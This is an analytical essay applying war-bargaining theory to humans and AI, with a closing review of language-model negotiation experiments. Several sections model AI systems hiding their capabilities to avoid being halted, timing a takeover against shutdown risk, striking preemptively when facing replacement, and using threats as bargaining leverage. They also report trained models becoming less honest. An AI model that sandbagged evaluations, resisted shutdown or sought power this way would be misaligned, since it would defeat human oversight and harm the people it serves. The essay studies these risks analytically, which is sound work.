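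Political scientists disagree about whether optimism itself causes wars. *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), by Fey and Ramsay, argues that it cannot. If both sides are willing to fight, each should realize that it has underestimated its opponent or overestimated itself, and they should settle. Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation for War*, reply that this argument assumes one side can impose peace on an opponent that prefers war. In a further paper, Fey and Ramsay let either side start a war alone and find that uncertainty about who would win can lead to war even when both sides are pessimistic, which makes such uncertainty look more dangerous. The 25-point limit is only a rough guide, because it treats the two estimates as fixed, whereas real opponents learn from each other's behaviour.

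### Why humans and AI might misjudge each other

In a paper published online in *AI & Society* in 2025, Goldstein argues that AI's strength would be unusually hard to judge. Developers measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, but nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AI have also never fought each other, whereas human rivals often have, with familiar weapons and some idea of what the other side has spent on its forces. A war between humans and AI might be mainly over information and control of the internet, and some weapons that work on people, such as biological ones, might not harm an AI.

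The way AI systems work also makes the outcome hard to predict. Training produces strategies that no designer wrote, so people have little insight into how a system would pursue its goals. A system that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising in a new setting. It may also make decisions in nanoseconds, and it is hard to say how much that speed would help in a war.

One objection is that all this shows only that the outcome would be uncertain, not that the two sides would disagree about it. If humans and the AI both thought the odds were about even, they could divide the resources accordingly, even if neither was confident in that estimate. An AI might know little more than its developers about how it would perform in a war, since it would never have fought one either.

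Goldstein accepts that uncertainty alone would not produce disagreement, but he gives three reasons to expect humans and AIs to disagree. They may analyze the same evidence differently and reach different conclusions. Humans may be overconfident, because many doubt that an AI could ever be a real opponent. Bluffing may also work better than usual when nobody has a reliable estimate to compare the bluff with.

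The second reason can have a large effect in the model. If humans are certain they would win and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, they will concede no more than a fifth of them. An AI that puts its own chance of winning above 25 per cent will prefer to fight. Humans who refuse to negotiate with a machine would offer even less.

However, these replies weaken the claim that even rational players might go to war. Goldstein says he assumes both sides act more or less rationally, but overconfidence is not rational, and Fearon classes different reasoning from the same evidence as a limit on rationality. Only bluffing fits the strict version of the theory. War may be no less likely as a result, since people are often overconfident, but the danger depends partly on human attitudes, which people could change without weakening AI.

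### Why a strong AI might hide its strength

An AI that wants a larger share has a reason to look strong, but it may have a better reason to look weak if people can still switch it off. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this situation. The AI is either highly capable or not, and either aligned with humans or misaligned. Humans run an evaluation meant to reveal its capability but not its alignment, then halt the AI or let it continue. A highly capable AI can show its ability or hide it. Hiding subtracts from its payoff, and the evaluation has some chance of detecting it.

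Suppose an AI values continuing at 10 and being halted at 0. Hiding its capability lowers its payoff by 2, and the evaluation catches 30 per cent of AIs that hide. Humans gain 2 from running a less capable AI, gain 10 from a highly capable aligned one and lose 40 from a highly capable misaligned one. If 30 per cent of AIs are misaligned, running an AI known to be highly capable gives humans an average payoff of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so they will halt any AI they find to be highly capable.

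An AI that shows its ability then gets 0, while one that hides it gets 0.7 × 10 − 2, or 5, so aligned and misaligned AIs both do better by hiding. Humans know this, but if only a fifth of AIs are highly capable, humans still gain on average by running the AIs that look weak. Mohseni proves that, under conditions like these, every highly capable AI hides its ability in any equilibrium where no player randomizes. Humans who caught an AI hiding its ability would learn that it was capable, but not whether it was aligned.

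When an aligned AI hides, humans let it run and gain 10. But misaligned AIs hide too, and the harm they do outweighs that gain, so humans' average payoff falls from 1.6 to 0.9.

The result has three main conditions. The AI must value continuing more than what it loses by hiding. Highly capable AIs must be fairly rare, no more than about 36 per cent of AIs in this example. If they were more common, humans would no longer gain by running every AI that looked weak. Humans must also be worried enough to halt an AI just for being capable. With these payoffs, they would let a capable AI run if the chance of misalignment were below 20 per cent, and it would then have no reason to hide.

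In Mohseni's model a halted AI stops, but an AI of moderate power might resist. Its earlier deception about its strength would then make a deal harder to reach. Suppose its real chance of winning a war is 60 per cent, but it has convinced humans that it is 20 per cent. If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the AI wants at least 48 per cent of them in a deal, but humans will concede only 36 per cent. If it now says that it is stronger than it seemed, they may well think it is bluffing. Secrecy might help the AI win the war that follows, but it would also have helped to cause that war. Both sides would be worse off than under a deal they could have made if they had agreed on the odds.

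### Keeping a war limited

Opponents who fail to prevent a war may still limit it, for example by sparing civilians or leaving some weapons unused. Goldstein argues that this too would be harder between humans and AI. He models the choice as a stag hunt with these payoffs:

| Limited or total war | Humans fight a limited war | Humans fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| AI fights a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
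| AI fights a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

It is an equilibrium for both sides to fight limited campaigns, and also for both to fight total ones. With these payoffs, a side should fight a limited campaign only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Enemies may have to form that expectation without an agreement, and Schelling argued that they do so through focal points. A focal point is an option that each side expects the other to choose because it stands out. If several people can win a prize by picking the same positive number without communicating, they tend to pick 1. In war, a shoreline can be a focal point, and so can a ban on nuclear weapons, because a rule against using any is easier to recognize than a rule against using more than seven.

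Schelling added that a limit works better if it applies to both sides, because each side can then answer a violation in kind. Goldstein worries that humans and AI would have few such limits. An AI force might have no civilians for humans to spare in return for the safety of their own. It might have no territory, and its data centres might stand inside human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing their own people. Even tit for tat, the strategy of treating an opponent as it has just treated you, requires some idea of what counts as the same treatment.

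Fearon doubts that stag hunts cause many wars, since two sides that both want the better outcome could simply talk. But a promise of restraint would prove little in Goldstein's table, because a side planning total war gets 0.3 if the other side holds back and 0.1 otherwise, so it would make the same promise. A visible limit that both sides had already respected would be more convincing.

Goldstein suggests setting such limits in advance. Humans could separate military AI systems from civilian ones, or give AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. In 1955 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that nuclear powers publish lists of how they would retaliate for each attack, and Goldstein adapts the idea by matching each human city with a cluster of computers.

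Such limits make a war less destructive, but they may also make it more likely. If the payoffs in the table are shares of the original resources, a limited war destroys 20 per cent of them and a total war destroys 80 per cent. Two sides that both expected a total war could reach a deal however much they disagreed about the odds. If they expected a limited war, a deal would be impossible once their estimates of the odds differed by more than 25 percentage points. The worst case would be two sides that went to war because they expected it to stay limited and then found no limit that both would respect.

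### Would better measurement help?

To reduce misjudgement, Goldstein recommends measuring AI better through benchmarks for abilities that matter in a war, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AI. He also suggests designing AIs to analyze evidence as humans do, so that both sides would reach similar estimates.

In the bargaining model, measurement brings peace only if it moves the two sides' estimates of the AI's chance of winning closer together. A secret test that raised the humans' estimate from 20 to 60 per cent would help if the AI already believed the higher figure. If the AI had also estimated 20 per cent, the test would do no harm, because humans would offer more than the AI expected. But a secret test that lowered the humans' estimate while the AI remained confident could remove the bargaining range, even if the test was accurate. War games that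 both sides could observe avoid this problem better than private tests because they give both sides the same evidence. They would also have to cover human strength, which an AI might misjudge as badly as humans misjudge the AI's.

The effect of an evaluation also depends on how humans use the results. In the example based on Mohseni's model, an evaluation that caught more than 80 per cent of the AIs that hid their capabilities would remove the incentive to hide. Humans would then halt every highly capable AI, including the 70 per cent that were aligned. With a less reliable evaluation, strong AIs would keep hiding to avoid being halted. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt an AI on capability alone. A test of alignment would let humans keep the AIs that they would benefit from running, and it would give those AIs a reason to show what they could do. But the test would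 only work if a misaligned AI could not pass it by pretending to be aligned.

Even perfect measurement would remove only one cause of war, and it could make another worse by showing humans that an AI's chance of winning was rising quickly.

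## Growing AI power and promises that cannot be kept

Humans and an AI could agree exactly on each side's odds of winning a war today and still fight, because both expect those odds to change. A power shift is a change in these odds over time. A preventive attack is an attack by a side that expects to be weaker later.

Suppose an AI is weak now but will be much stronger in a few years. It would promise to keep today's terms if that stopped humans from shutting it down, and humans would accept if they could rely on the promise. But once the AI is strong, it can demand more by threatening to fight, and nobody can hold it to the old terms. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting fails because one of them would have a reason to break it later.

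### A two-round example

In a two-round model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources in each round. War destroys a fifth of the resources, and the winner of a war in round one takes what is left in both rounds. Humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning in round one, so attacking then is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.44 units, to them.

If the humans keep the peace, they can get at most the whole unit in round one. In round two, the AI will offer them only what they could get by fighting, which is 0.8 times their chance of winning at that point. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 plus 0.8 times that chance. This is less than 1.44 if the humans' chance of winning in round two is below 55 per cent, which means the AI's chance is above 45 per cent.

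| AI's chance of winning in round two | Humans' payoff from attacking now | Humans' highest payoff from peace | Humans' better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.44 | 1.72 | Peace |
| 30% | 1.44 | 1.56 | Peace |
| 45% | 1.44 | 1.44 | Either |
| 60% | 1.44 | 1.32 | Attack |
| 80% | 1.44 | 1.16 | Attack |

In the last row, the AI gets only 0.16 on average if humans attack. Both sides would prefer a deal in which the AI took nothing in round one and 0.4 in round two, since humans would then get 1.6. But when round two came, the AI could offer humans the 0.16 they would get from a war and keep 0.84 for itself. Humans can foresee this, so they attack.

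The AI's potential to grow stronger leaves it worse off here. An AI that could grow only to 45 per cent would get 0.56 in round two if humans left it alone, while one that could grow to 80 per cent gets 0.16 because humans act before it grows.

Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears a later attack. Each side in the model knows exactly what the other wants, so the distrust doesn't come from doubts about the rival's motives. An AI could therefore prove that it had no wish to harm anyone and still face a preventive attack, if humans expected it to bargain hard later.

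Fearon's historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria would have had no way to enforce the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that Germany's fear caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made its leaders more willing to risk war.

### What the 45 per cent depends on

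The threshold depends on the AI making the offers in round two. If humans made the offers, they would give the AI only what it could get by fighting and keep the rest. In that case, they would attack only if the AI's later chance of winning was above 70 per cent.

This second version matches a general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), which is that bargaining breaks down when the growing side's payoff from fighting would rise by more than a war would destroy. In the example, a war in round one would destroy 0.4 units, so the AI's payoff from fighting would have to rise from 0.16 to more than 0.56 for bargaining to break down.

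A longer future makes peace harder, because humans would have to live with the worse terms for longer. Powell shows that if the game never ends and both sides are very patient, a single jump in the AI's chance of winning leads to war when it is larger than *d* / (1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, the limit is 25 percentage points, which is also the most the two sides can disagree about the odds if a deal can still be reached. Powell finds the same limit for the advantage of striking first, since a side that negotiates instead of attacking gives that advantage to its opponent.

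The temptation to attack preventively also depends on human strength today, and it is greatest while the AI is still weak. If humans had only a 60 per cent chance of winning now, an attack would be worth 0.96 to them, less than the one unit they could get in the first round of peace, so they wouldn't attack however strong the AI was going to become.

Guarding against a rival also uses resources, which Powell treats as a separate cause of war. If humans must spend 0.1 units in each round of peace guarding against the AI, and victory would make this unnecessary, peace is worth 0.2 less to them. They then attack once the AI's later chance of winning exceeds 20 per cent, instead of 45.

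The example also assumes that victory ends the conflict permanently. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) objects that the standard theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection is persuasive for AI, because humans who destroyed one system would still know how to build another, and a rival company or country might do so. If an equally strong AI appeared in round two anyway, victory in round one would give humans at most 0.8 units in that round, compared with a whole unit in peace, and no benefit afterwards, so they would have no reason to attack.

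### Three sources of growth

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI's chance of winning to rise. First, researchers have found that language models become more accurate by a predictable amount each time developers multiply the data or computing power used in training. Second, models sometimes gain an ability suddenly instead of gradually. Third, AI systems may help build better AI systems, so each improvement could speed up the next.

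The evidence for steady growth is strong. Goldstein notes that the link between training resources and accuracy has held as developers increased data and computing power by many factors of ten, and that developers have a financial incentive to keep investing. AI's chance of winning a war may rise less steadily, because better AI also strengthens humans' defence as long as some of the systems stay on their side.

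Some evidence suggests that AI can gain particular skills suddenly. Goldstein cites 2022 experiments by Wei and colleagues, who found that language models trained with more computing power suddenly improved on various benchmarks, managing tasks they could not do at all before.

A jump in the AI's power can provoke an attack beforehand only if humans fear it might happen. Suppose humans in the two-round example think the AI's chance of winning will either stay at 10 per cent or jump to 90 per cent. They do better by attacking if they think the probability of the jump is above about 44 per cent. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy's argument that a fast shift also adds to the danger because leaders treat it as a sign of how far their rival will eventually overtake them, and because it leaves them less time to find allies or reach a settlement.

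Self-improvement could bring the fastest shift of the three. AI systems already help improve other AI systems, and Goldstein cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that this could lead to exponential growth in capability. But if the supply of computing power also limits progress, AI could do most of the research without each improvement speeding up the next.

### When the concession itself moves power

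Some bargains are hard to make because carrying them out would shift the balance of power. Goldstein argues that letting an AI improve itself would put it in a better position to demand more from humans, while humans would be in a better position to demand more from an AI that accepted an off-switch. He concludes that there is no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to it would shift some power to the AI.

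That conclusion is too strong if the sides can divide the concession into small enough pieces. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that bargain over territory, where holding more territory improves a state's chance of winning a war. Fearon proves that the weaker state never fights to avoid endless concessions, provided that a small transfer of land always changes the odds of winning only slightly. The stronger state can always find a demand so small that resisting it is not worth a war.

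War becomes possible when a small concession causes a large jump in the other side's power, as when a state gives up a mountain pass. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can be enough if the sides are patient, because the fixed cost of a war is tiny compared with what is at stake over an endless future. Powell instead assumes that war destroys a fixed fraction *d* of the resources, and finds that the jump must be at least *d* / (1 − *d*). If war destroys a fifth of the resources, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points.

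This makes an off-switch harder to bargain over than computing power. Humans can let an AI have more chips a few at a time, but a switch that works reliably might change the odds by far more than 25 points the day someone installs it. The sides might do better with a series of smaller steps, such as switches that each cover one data centre.

Goldstein cites Fearon's result as a reason to think gradual power shifts are safer in general. But in Fearon's model, power comes from the thing the states are dividing, so they control how fast it shifts. The result therefore covers an AI that gains power because people give it more computers and wider permissions, but not one that gains power through research that no bargain controls.

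A side can also lose everything without a war. Suppose a side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the resources, its discount factor is 0.9, and a war would cost it as much as it would gain from holding everything for one round. An opponent that makes all the offers can then take 1 per cent of the total resources in every round. A side that began with half would have nothing after 50 rounds, and it would never have gained by fighting. If resources did not affect power, the opponent would take 10 per cent at once and then stop.

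The outcome of such a process depends on how strongly resources affect the odds of winning. If a small gain in resources greatly improves those odds, the side that starts out clearly weaker loses nearly everything. If the effect is small, concessions lead to a stable and roughly equal division. Nobody knows which case would apply to humans and AI.

### Whether an AI should wait

Saklakov concludes that a misaligned AI will almost always have an incentive to confront humans, but this conclusion does not specify when it would act. An AI whose power is growing has a reason to wait, because it risks a great deal by fighting now instead of later, when it expects better odds, and loses little by cooperating in the meantime.

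The risk of shutdown, by contrast, favours fighting now, and a small extension of Saklakov's model weighs this risk against the gain in power from waiting. Suppose an AI has a discount factor of 0.99, loses nothing by fighting and has a 60 per cent chance of a successful takeover now. It can fight at once, or cooperate for one more step and then fight if it is still running. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, it should wait if its chance of success will rise by more than about 0.2 percentage points. With a 5 per cent chance of shutdown, the rise must be more than 2.7 points, and with a 20 per cent chance, about 14.5 points.

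An AI that knows it will be switched off after the current step has almost nothing to lose by fighting. If cooperation is worth 1 to it and a secure future is worth 99, it gains by fighting whenever its chance of success is above about 1 per cent. If fighting also lowered its payoff by 10, that threshold would rise to about 11 per cent. Announcing when a misaligned system will be replaced could therefore provoke it to fight sooner than it otherwise would.

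Progress in AI may not make an existing system stronger, since companies often make progress by replacing old systems with new ones. Unless its successors share its goals, a system facing replacement is a declining power and has its own motive for a preventive attack. An AI has the most reason to wait if it expects to receive the improvements itself.

Goldstein notes that a rising side may foresee a preventive attack and strike first rather than wait. In the two-round example, an AI that expected humans to attack would get 0.16 by waiting. If a surprise attack raised its chance of winning from 10 to 20 per cent, it would get 0.32, so it would strike first even though it would probably lose.

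### When humans halt development

Humans may be able to stop an AI's growth without a war. Mohseni models this choice in two periods. Humans and an AI first agree on how to divide resources. Humans can then either halt the transition to a more capable AI and keep the first agreement, or let the transition continue and bargain again. By the second period, the AI may have more bargaining power and more independence, meaning the fraction of its output it could maintain without human labour, institutions or infrastructure.

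Humans halt the AI's development if they expect less from the second agreement than they have under the first. Mohseni proves that if humans would halt at some level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level for which an agreement exists. The AI's growing advantages again work against it, because they lead humans to stop its development.

A halt can leave both sides worse off. In one of Mohseni's numerical examples, the AI puts a weight of 0.8 on human welfare and 0.2 on its own goal. The first agreement gives humans all the resources and a payoff of about 0.95. In the second period, better technology would let humans reach the same payoff with 30 per cent of the resources. The AI could use the other 70 per cent for its own goal, at fifty times its earlier productivity. But if the AI no longer needed humans and held nearly all the bargaining power,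 humans would get a payoff of only about 0.13, so they halt.

If the AI could bind itself in the first period to leave humans slightly more than 30 per cent, both sides would gain from continuing. Mohseni shows that with such a promise, humans would never halt when some available division would leave both sides better off than halting. They would still halt when no such division exists.

The example also has a surprising result about alignment. Mohseni varied the AI's later independence and bargaining power across a grid and counted the combinations in which humans would choose a wasteful halt.

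| Weight the AI puts on human welfare | Combinations with a wasteful halt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | None |

Moderate alignment makes wasteful halts more common because it improves the first agreement, which gives humans more to protect. The percentages come from one set of assumptions and are not forecasts, but they suggest that an AI that treats people well today could give them a stronger reason to stop it from changing.

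### Capping growth and committing early

Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) supports this kind of remedy with a two-period model in which war never occurs if the sides can bargain over the sources of their power as well as over the prize. A rising side that gives up weapons now doesn't need anyone to trust its promises, because it will lack the strength to break them. States have made such deals, as when the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987.

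The AI in the two-round example should welcome a cap on its power. It gets 0.16 if it is on course for an 80 per cent chance of winning, but could get up to 0.56 if something reliably held that chance to 45 per cent. The cap must limit how strong the AI eventually becomes. Suppose slower research only moved the jump in power from round two to round five. Humans would have no reason to attack in round one, but in round four they would face the same choice as before. A delay helps only if people use it to change something else, such as the AI's goals.

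Chadefaux also explains why bargaining over power can fail. Bargaining is harder when the sources of power have other uses, and the chips that might help an AI win a war are also valuable in peacetime. Third parties are another obstacle, because a company that capped its own systems would have little protection against a rival that did not, and the rival's AI might be the one that humans had to fear. Chadefaux finds that bargaining can also break down if one side values the future more than the other, and a machine that expects to run indefinitely may well value it more than humans do.

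Mohseni advises building devices, while humans can still halt AI development, that commit AI to future terms. Those terms must be bargained over, and humans will get better ones while they have more leverage. But the device must later bind an AI that may be able to outthink its enforcers. A cap avoids part of this problem, because its enforcers face an AI that has not yet surpassed them.

Both remedies also require humans to keep their promises. An AI that accepts a cap or an off-switch gives up the strength that would have protected it, and humans could then demand more or shut it down anyway. Humans have the most leverage during the same period when they would lose the least from a preventive attack, so an AI would have good reason to doubt an offer made then.

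## How patience, fallback positions and skill divide a bargain

Two sides that trust each other's promises still have to agree on how much each gets. In the earlier example, where a war would destroy a fifth of the resources and each side had an even chance of winning, both sides would rather accept any deal that gave the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 of the total than fight. A more capable AI might get a deal near the top of that range, or move the whole range upwards, without going to war.

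### Fallbacks and bargaining power

In 1950 John Nash proposed choosing the deal in the range that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. A side's gain is what it gets in the deal minus its fallback, also called its disagreement point. If both sides value resources in proportion to the amount, each gets its fallback plus half of the surplus, which is the total minus both fallbacks.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, point out that Nash took the two sides to be "equal in bargaining skill". Later economists dropped this assumption by letting one side's gain count for more than the other's. Let *b* be the AI's bargaining power, meaning the fraction of the surplus that it wins, and let *A* and *H* be the fallbacks of the AI and of humans. Then:

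AI's share = *A* + *b*(1 − *A* − *H*)

| | AI's fallback | Human fallback | Surplus | AI's power | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Humans have a worse fallback | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| The AI also has more power | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.78 |

The AI's fallback is the same in all three rows. The AI's share rises first because humans need the deal more, and then because the AI wins more of the surplus.

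A side can even gain by making both fallbacks worse. Suppose that, in the starting position, the AI threatens an action that would lower the humans' fallback by 0.2 and its own by 0.1 if talks fail. Both fallbacks become 0.2, and the AI's share rises from 0.45 to 0.5. Nash studied this in 1953 with a game in which each side first binds itself to a threat and then bargains. If the AI were not bound, humans could ignore a threat that it would not want to carry out.

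Mohseni uses the version with unequal power for humans and AI. He stresses that bargaining guarantees humans only their fallback, which may be less than they had before AI existed. Suppose humans had 0.4 before AI, and the AI can now reduce them to 0.1 if talks fail. In the last row of the table, they accept 0.22. The deal is peaceful and wastes nothing, but leaves them with about half of what they had before. An AI that could manage without human work would have a better fallback, which would reduce the human share further.

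If the fallback is a war, the surplus equals what the war would destroy. So the more destructive the war would be, the more each side's share depends on its bargaining power rather than its odds of winning. The next table gives the AI's share.

| | War destroys 20% | War destroys 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds, equal bargaining power | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI has a 90% chance of winning, equal power | 0.82 | 0.58 |
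| Even odds, AI has bargaining power of 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

### Patience as a source of power

Nash's rule does not explain where bargaining power comes from. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, traced it to what players lose when agreement is delayed. In his model, two players take turns proposing how to divide one unit. If one refuses an offer, a round passes before that player can make a counteroffer.

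Let δ₁ be the AI's discount factor, which again measures its patience, and δ₂ the humans'. The solution follows from what each side would get by refusing:

1. Let *x* be what the AI keeps when it makes the offer, and *y* what humans keep when they make it.
2. Humans who refuse will get *y* a round later, which is worth δ₂*y* now. The AI needs to offer them only that much, so 1 − *x* = δ₂*y*.
3. By the same reasoning, humans need to offer the AI only δ₁*x*, so 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*.
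4. Putting the two together gives *x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

With a discount factor of 0.99 for the AI and 0.90 for humans, the AI gets 0.1 / 0.109, or about 92 per cent, when it proposes first. It still gets about 91 per cent when humans propose first. If both sides had a discount factor of 0.90, the first proposer would get 53 per cent.

The players settle on the first offer, so the patient side never has to wait. It benefits because both sides know that waiting would hurt the less patient side more. When offers come very quickly, the result is the same as Nash's solution with unequal bargaining power, which in this example is about 0.91 for the AI.

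The size of the advantage depends on how delay reduces each side's payoff. Rubinstein also considers players who lose a fixed amount in each round, regardless of how much is left to divide. A small difference in these losses then decides nearly the whole division. If the AI loses 0.01 per round and humans lose 0.02, the AI takes everything when it proposes first, and humans keep only 0.01 when they propose first.

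Evidence from ordinary commerce gives the theory some support. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes research on more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers paid lower prices and experienced traders captured more of the surplus.

The prediction does not hold with more than two players. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein give an example in which three players take turns and any division can be an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least one half. The 92 per cent figure therefore assumes that humans bargain as one player and the AI as another.

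### Would an AI be more patient?

An AI might be more patient than humans, because it could run indefinitely and has no elections to win or retirement to save for. Humans may also become less patient as they come to depend on AI. A company that loses revenue every day its AI refuses to work has a reason to settle quickly, even if its managers are far-sighted.

But an AI that humans can switch off has a reason to settle quickly. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance between rounds that someone shuts down the AI in the main example, leaving humans with everything. The AI's share when it proposes first then falls from 92 to 79 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, its share falls to 36 per cent. A company's plan to replace a model within months would have a similar effect, unless the model cared as much about its successor's share as about its own.

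Talks can also collapse for reasons that neither side controls. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) treats this risk as a separate motive for settling. The risk threatens both sides alike, so it reduces the advantage of patience. The AI in the main example gets 91 per cent if there is no risk of collapse, 65 per cent if the risk is 10 per cent per period, and 53 per cent if it is 50 per cent per period. These figures assume that a collapse would leave both sides with nothing and that offers follow each other quickly.

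As the risk of bargaining collapsing grows, each side's fallback position matters more and its patience matters less. An AI that let a dispute become more likely to end in accidental war might gain from the humans' poor fallback position, but it would lose much of the advantage of its patience.

### What a difference in speed does

If both sides make offers faster, the division hardly changes, because each loses less per round in the same proportion. But if only one side gets faster, its share grows. Suppose both sides lose 1 per cent of the value with each day of delay, but the AI needs one day to prepare a counteroffer and humans need nine. Humans who refuse an offer must then wait nine days to make their own, while the AI waits only one. The AI gets about 90 per cent, although the two sides are equally patient. If it could answer within a second, it would get almost everything.

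Humans could remove this advantage by insisting that each side reply once a week. They could also have other AI systems prepare their counteroffers, if they trusted those systems to be on their side.

Fast thinking might even make an AI less patient. If an AI ran a hundred times faster than a person and discounted the future by 1 per cent for each day on its own clock, a delay of one calendar day would leave a deal worth 37 per cent as much to it. Bargaining in rounds of one calendar day against humans who discounted by 1 per cent per calendar day, it would get less than 2 per cent of what was being divided. Whether speed helps the AI depends on whether it discounts the future by calendar time or by its own clock.

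### When a side can choose to fight

In the models so far, a side's fallback always affects its share. That is reasonable if disagreement might turn into war by accident, but a side can also give up on talks and choose war. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) adds this choice to Rubinstein's game by letting either side try to impose a settlement, at some loss to itself.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explain that a side's option to leave the talks affects the deal only if leaving is worth more than that side would get by staying, because otherwise the threat to leave is empty. When leaving is worth more, that side gets exactly what leaving is worth, and the other side keeps the rest.

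Suppose humans and an AI are equally patient, offers follow each other quickly, and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each side gets half unless one could get more by fighting. Fighting is worth 0.8 times the AI's chance of winning to the AI, so that chance doesn't affect the deal until it exceeds 62.5 per cent. At 90 per cent, the AI gets 0.72 of the resources, compared with 0.82 under Nash's formula. Humans do better when war is a deliberate choice because the AI cannot claim both the value of fighting and half the resources saved by avoiding war.

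This conclusion depends on when a side can leave. In the standard version, a side can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so its opponent always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. If a side can leave as soon as its own offer is refused, it can present that offer as final. There are then several equilibria, and in some of them the opponent believes the threat to leave and gives way. An AI system that could act as soon as humans refused its offer might be well placed to bargain this way.

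### How language models respond to patience and leverage

Researchers have tested parts of this theory by having language models bargain with each other. The largest test of patience, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), ran 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a seller that can make a product for 30 per unit bargains over quantity and payment with a buyer that can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The two agents exchange offers and messages for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Both agents' prompts include how patient each side is.

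Patience increased a bargainer's share of the surplus, but by less than the theory predicts. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers with a discount factor of 0.4 got 40 per cent from sellers with a factor of 0.9, compared with a predicted share of about 13 per cent. When Liang and Xu reversed the two factors, buyers got 71 per cent, compared with a predicted 91 per cent or so. All nine models settled closer to an even split than predicted.

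The design of the main experiment explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in buyers' shares, and patience accounted for 90 per cent of that explained variation. Patience was only a number in a prompt. A round of bargaining took seconds, and the models lost nothing real by continuing. The experiment therefore shows how models act when told to be patient, but not how patient a model with its own goals would be. It also suggests that a firm could get better terms by giving its agent a discount factor that doesn't match the firm's real cost of waiting.

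Other models made little use of their fallbacks. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), four small OpenAI models each bargained with themselves 100 times over the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Humans given the same task in an existing dataset typically settled at $230,000. Two of the four models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus.

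Shah and colleagues then varied each side's alternatives and time pressure. With a full description of the house, GPT-4.1-nano's median price was 235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak, and GPT-4o-mini's was 225,000 in both cases. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but four small models are weak evidence for that. The more capable models in Liang and Xu's experiment did respond to their position, perhaps in part because the prompts gave it as a number.

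Better information did not reliably help, either. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models trade cheap goods such as rice and soap. Buyer and seller named prices at the same time for up to six rounds, and traded at the midpoint once the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price. In some trials, one side knew the other's limit, while the other knew only a range.

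The uninformed side got more than half of the surplus with all five models, although related theory predicts that the informed side will take most of it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, uninformed buyers got 70 per cent of the surplus and uninformed sellers 68 per cent. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 59 and 67 per cent.

The offers explain why. In about two thirds of trials, uninformed agents opened with a price the other side could not accept. The informed agents made less demanding opening offers and conceded more. They also misled their opponents about their own limits, but this did not get them better prices.

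Training can make models bargain harder. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train the small model Qwen3-8B to make as much money as possible. It got better deals and became less honest. When they trained buyer and seller together, both came to bargain aggressively, in a way that favoured the seller and reduced their combined gains. The soft bargaining of models without this training is therefore poor evidence of how an AI trained to win would bargain.

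### Whether the stronger model gets more

Liang and Xu measured the effect of capability by pairing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 got 65 per cent of the surplus as the seller and 52 per cent as the buyer. Swapping the models' roles therefore changed the buyer's share by about 17 percentage points, while changing which side was patient changed it by about 40. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did, so part of its skill was a greater willingness to wait.

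Capability was a poor predictor of bargaining results across companies. Among the three companies' top models, Google's Gemini-3-Pro did best, keeping 67 per cent of the surplus as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent as a seller, although it was far more capable than many models in the study. Liang and Xu could not tell which part of each company's training produced these differences.

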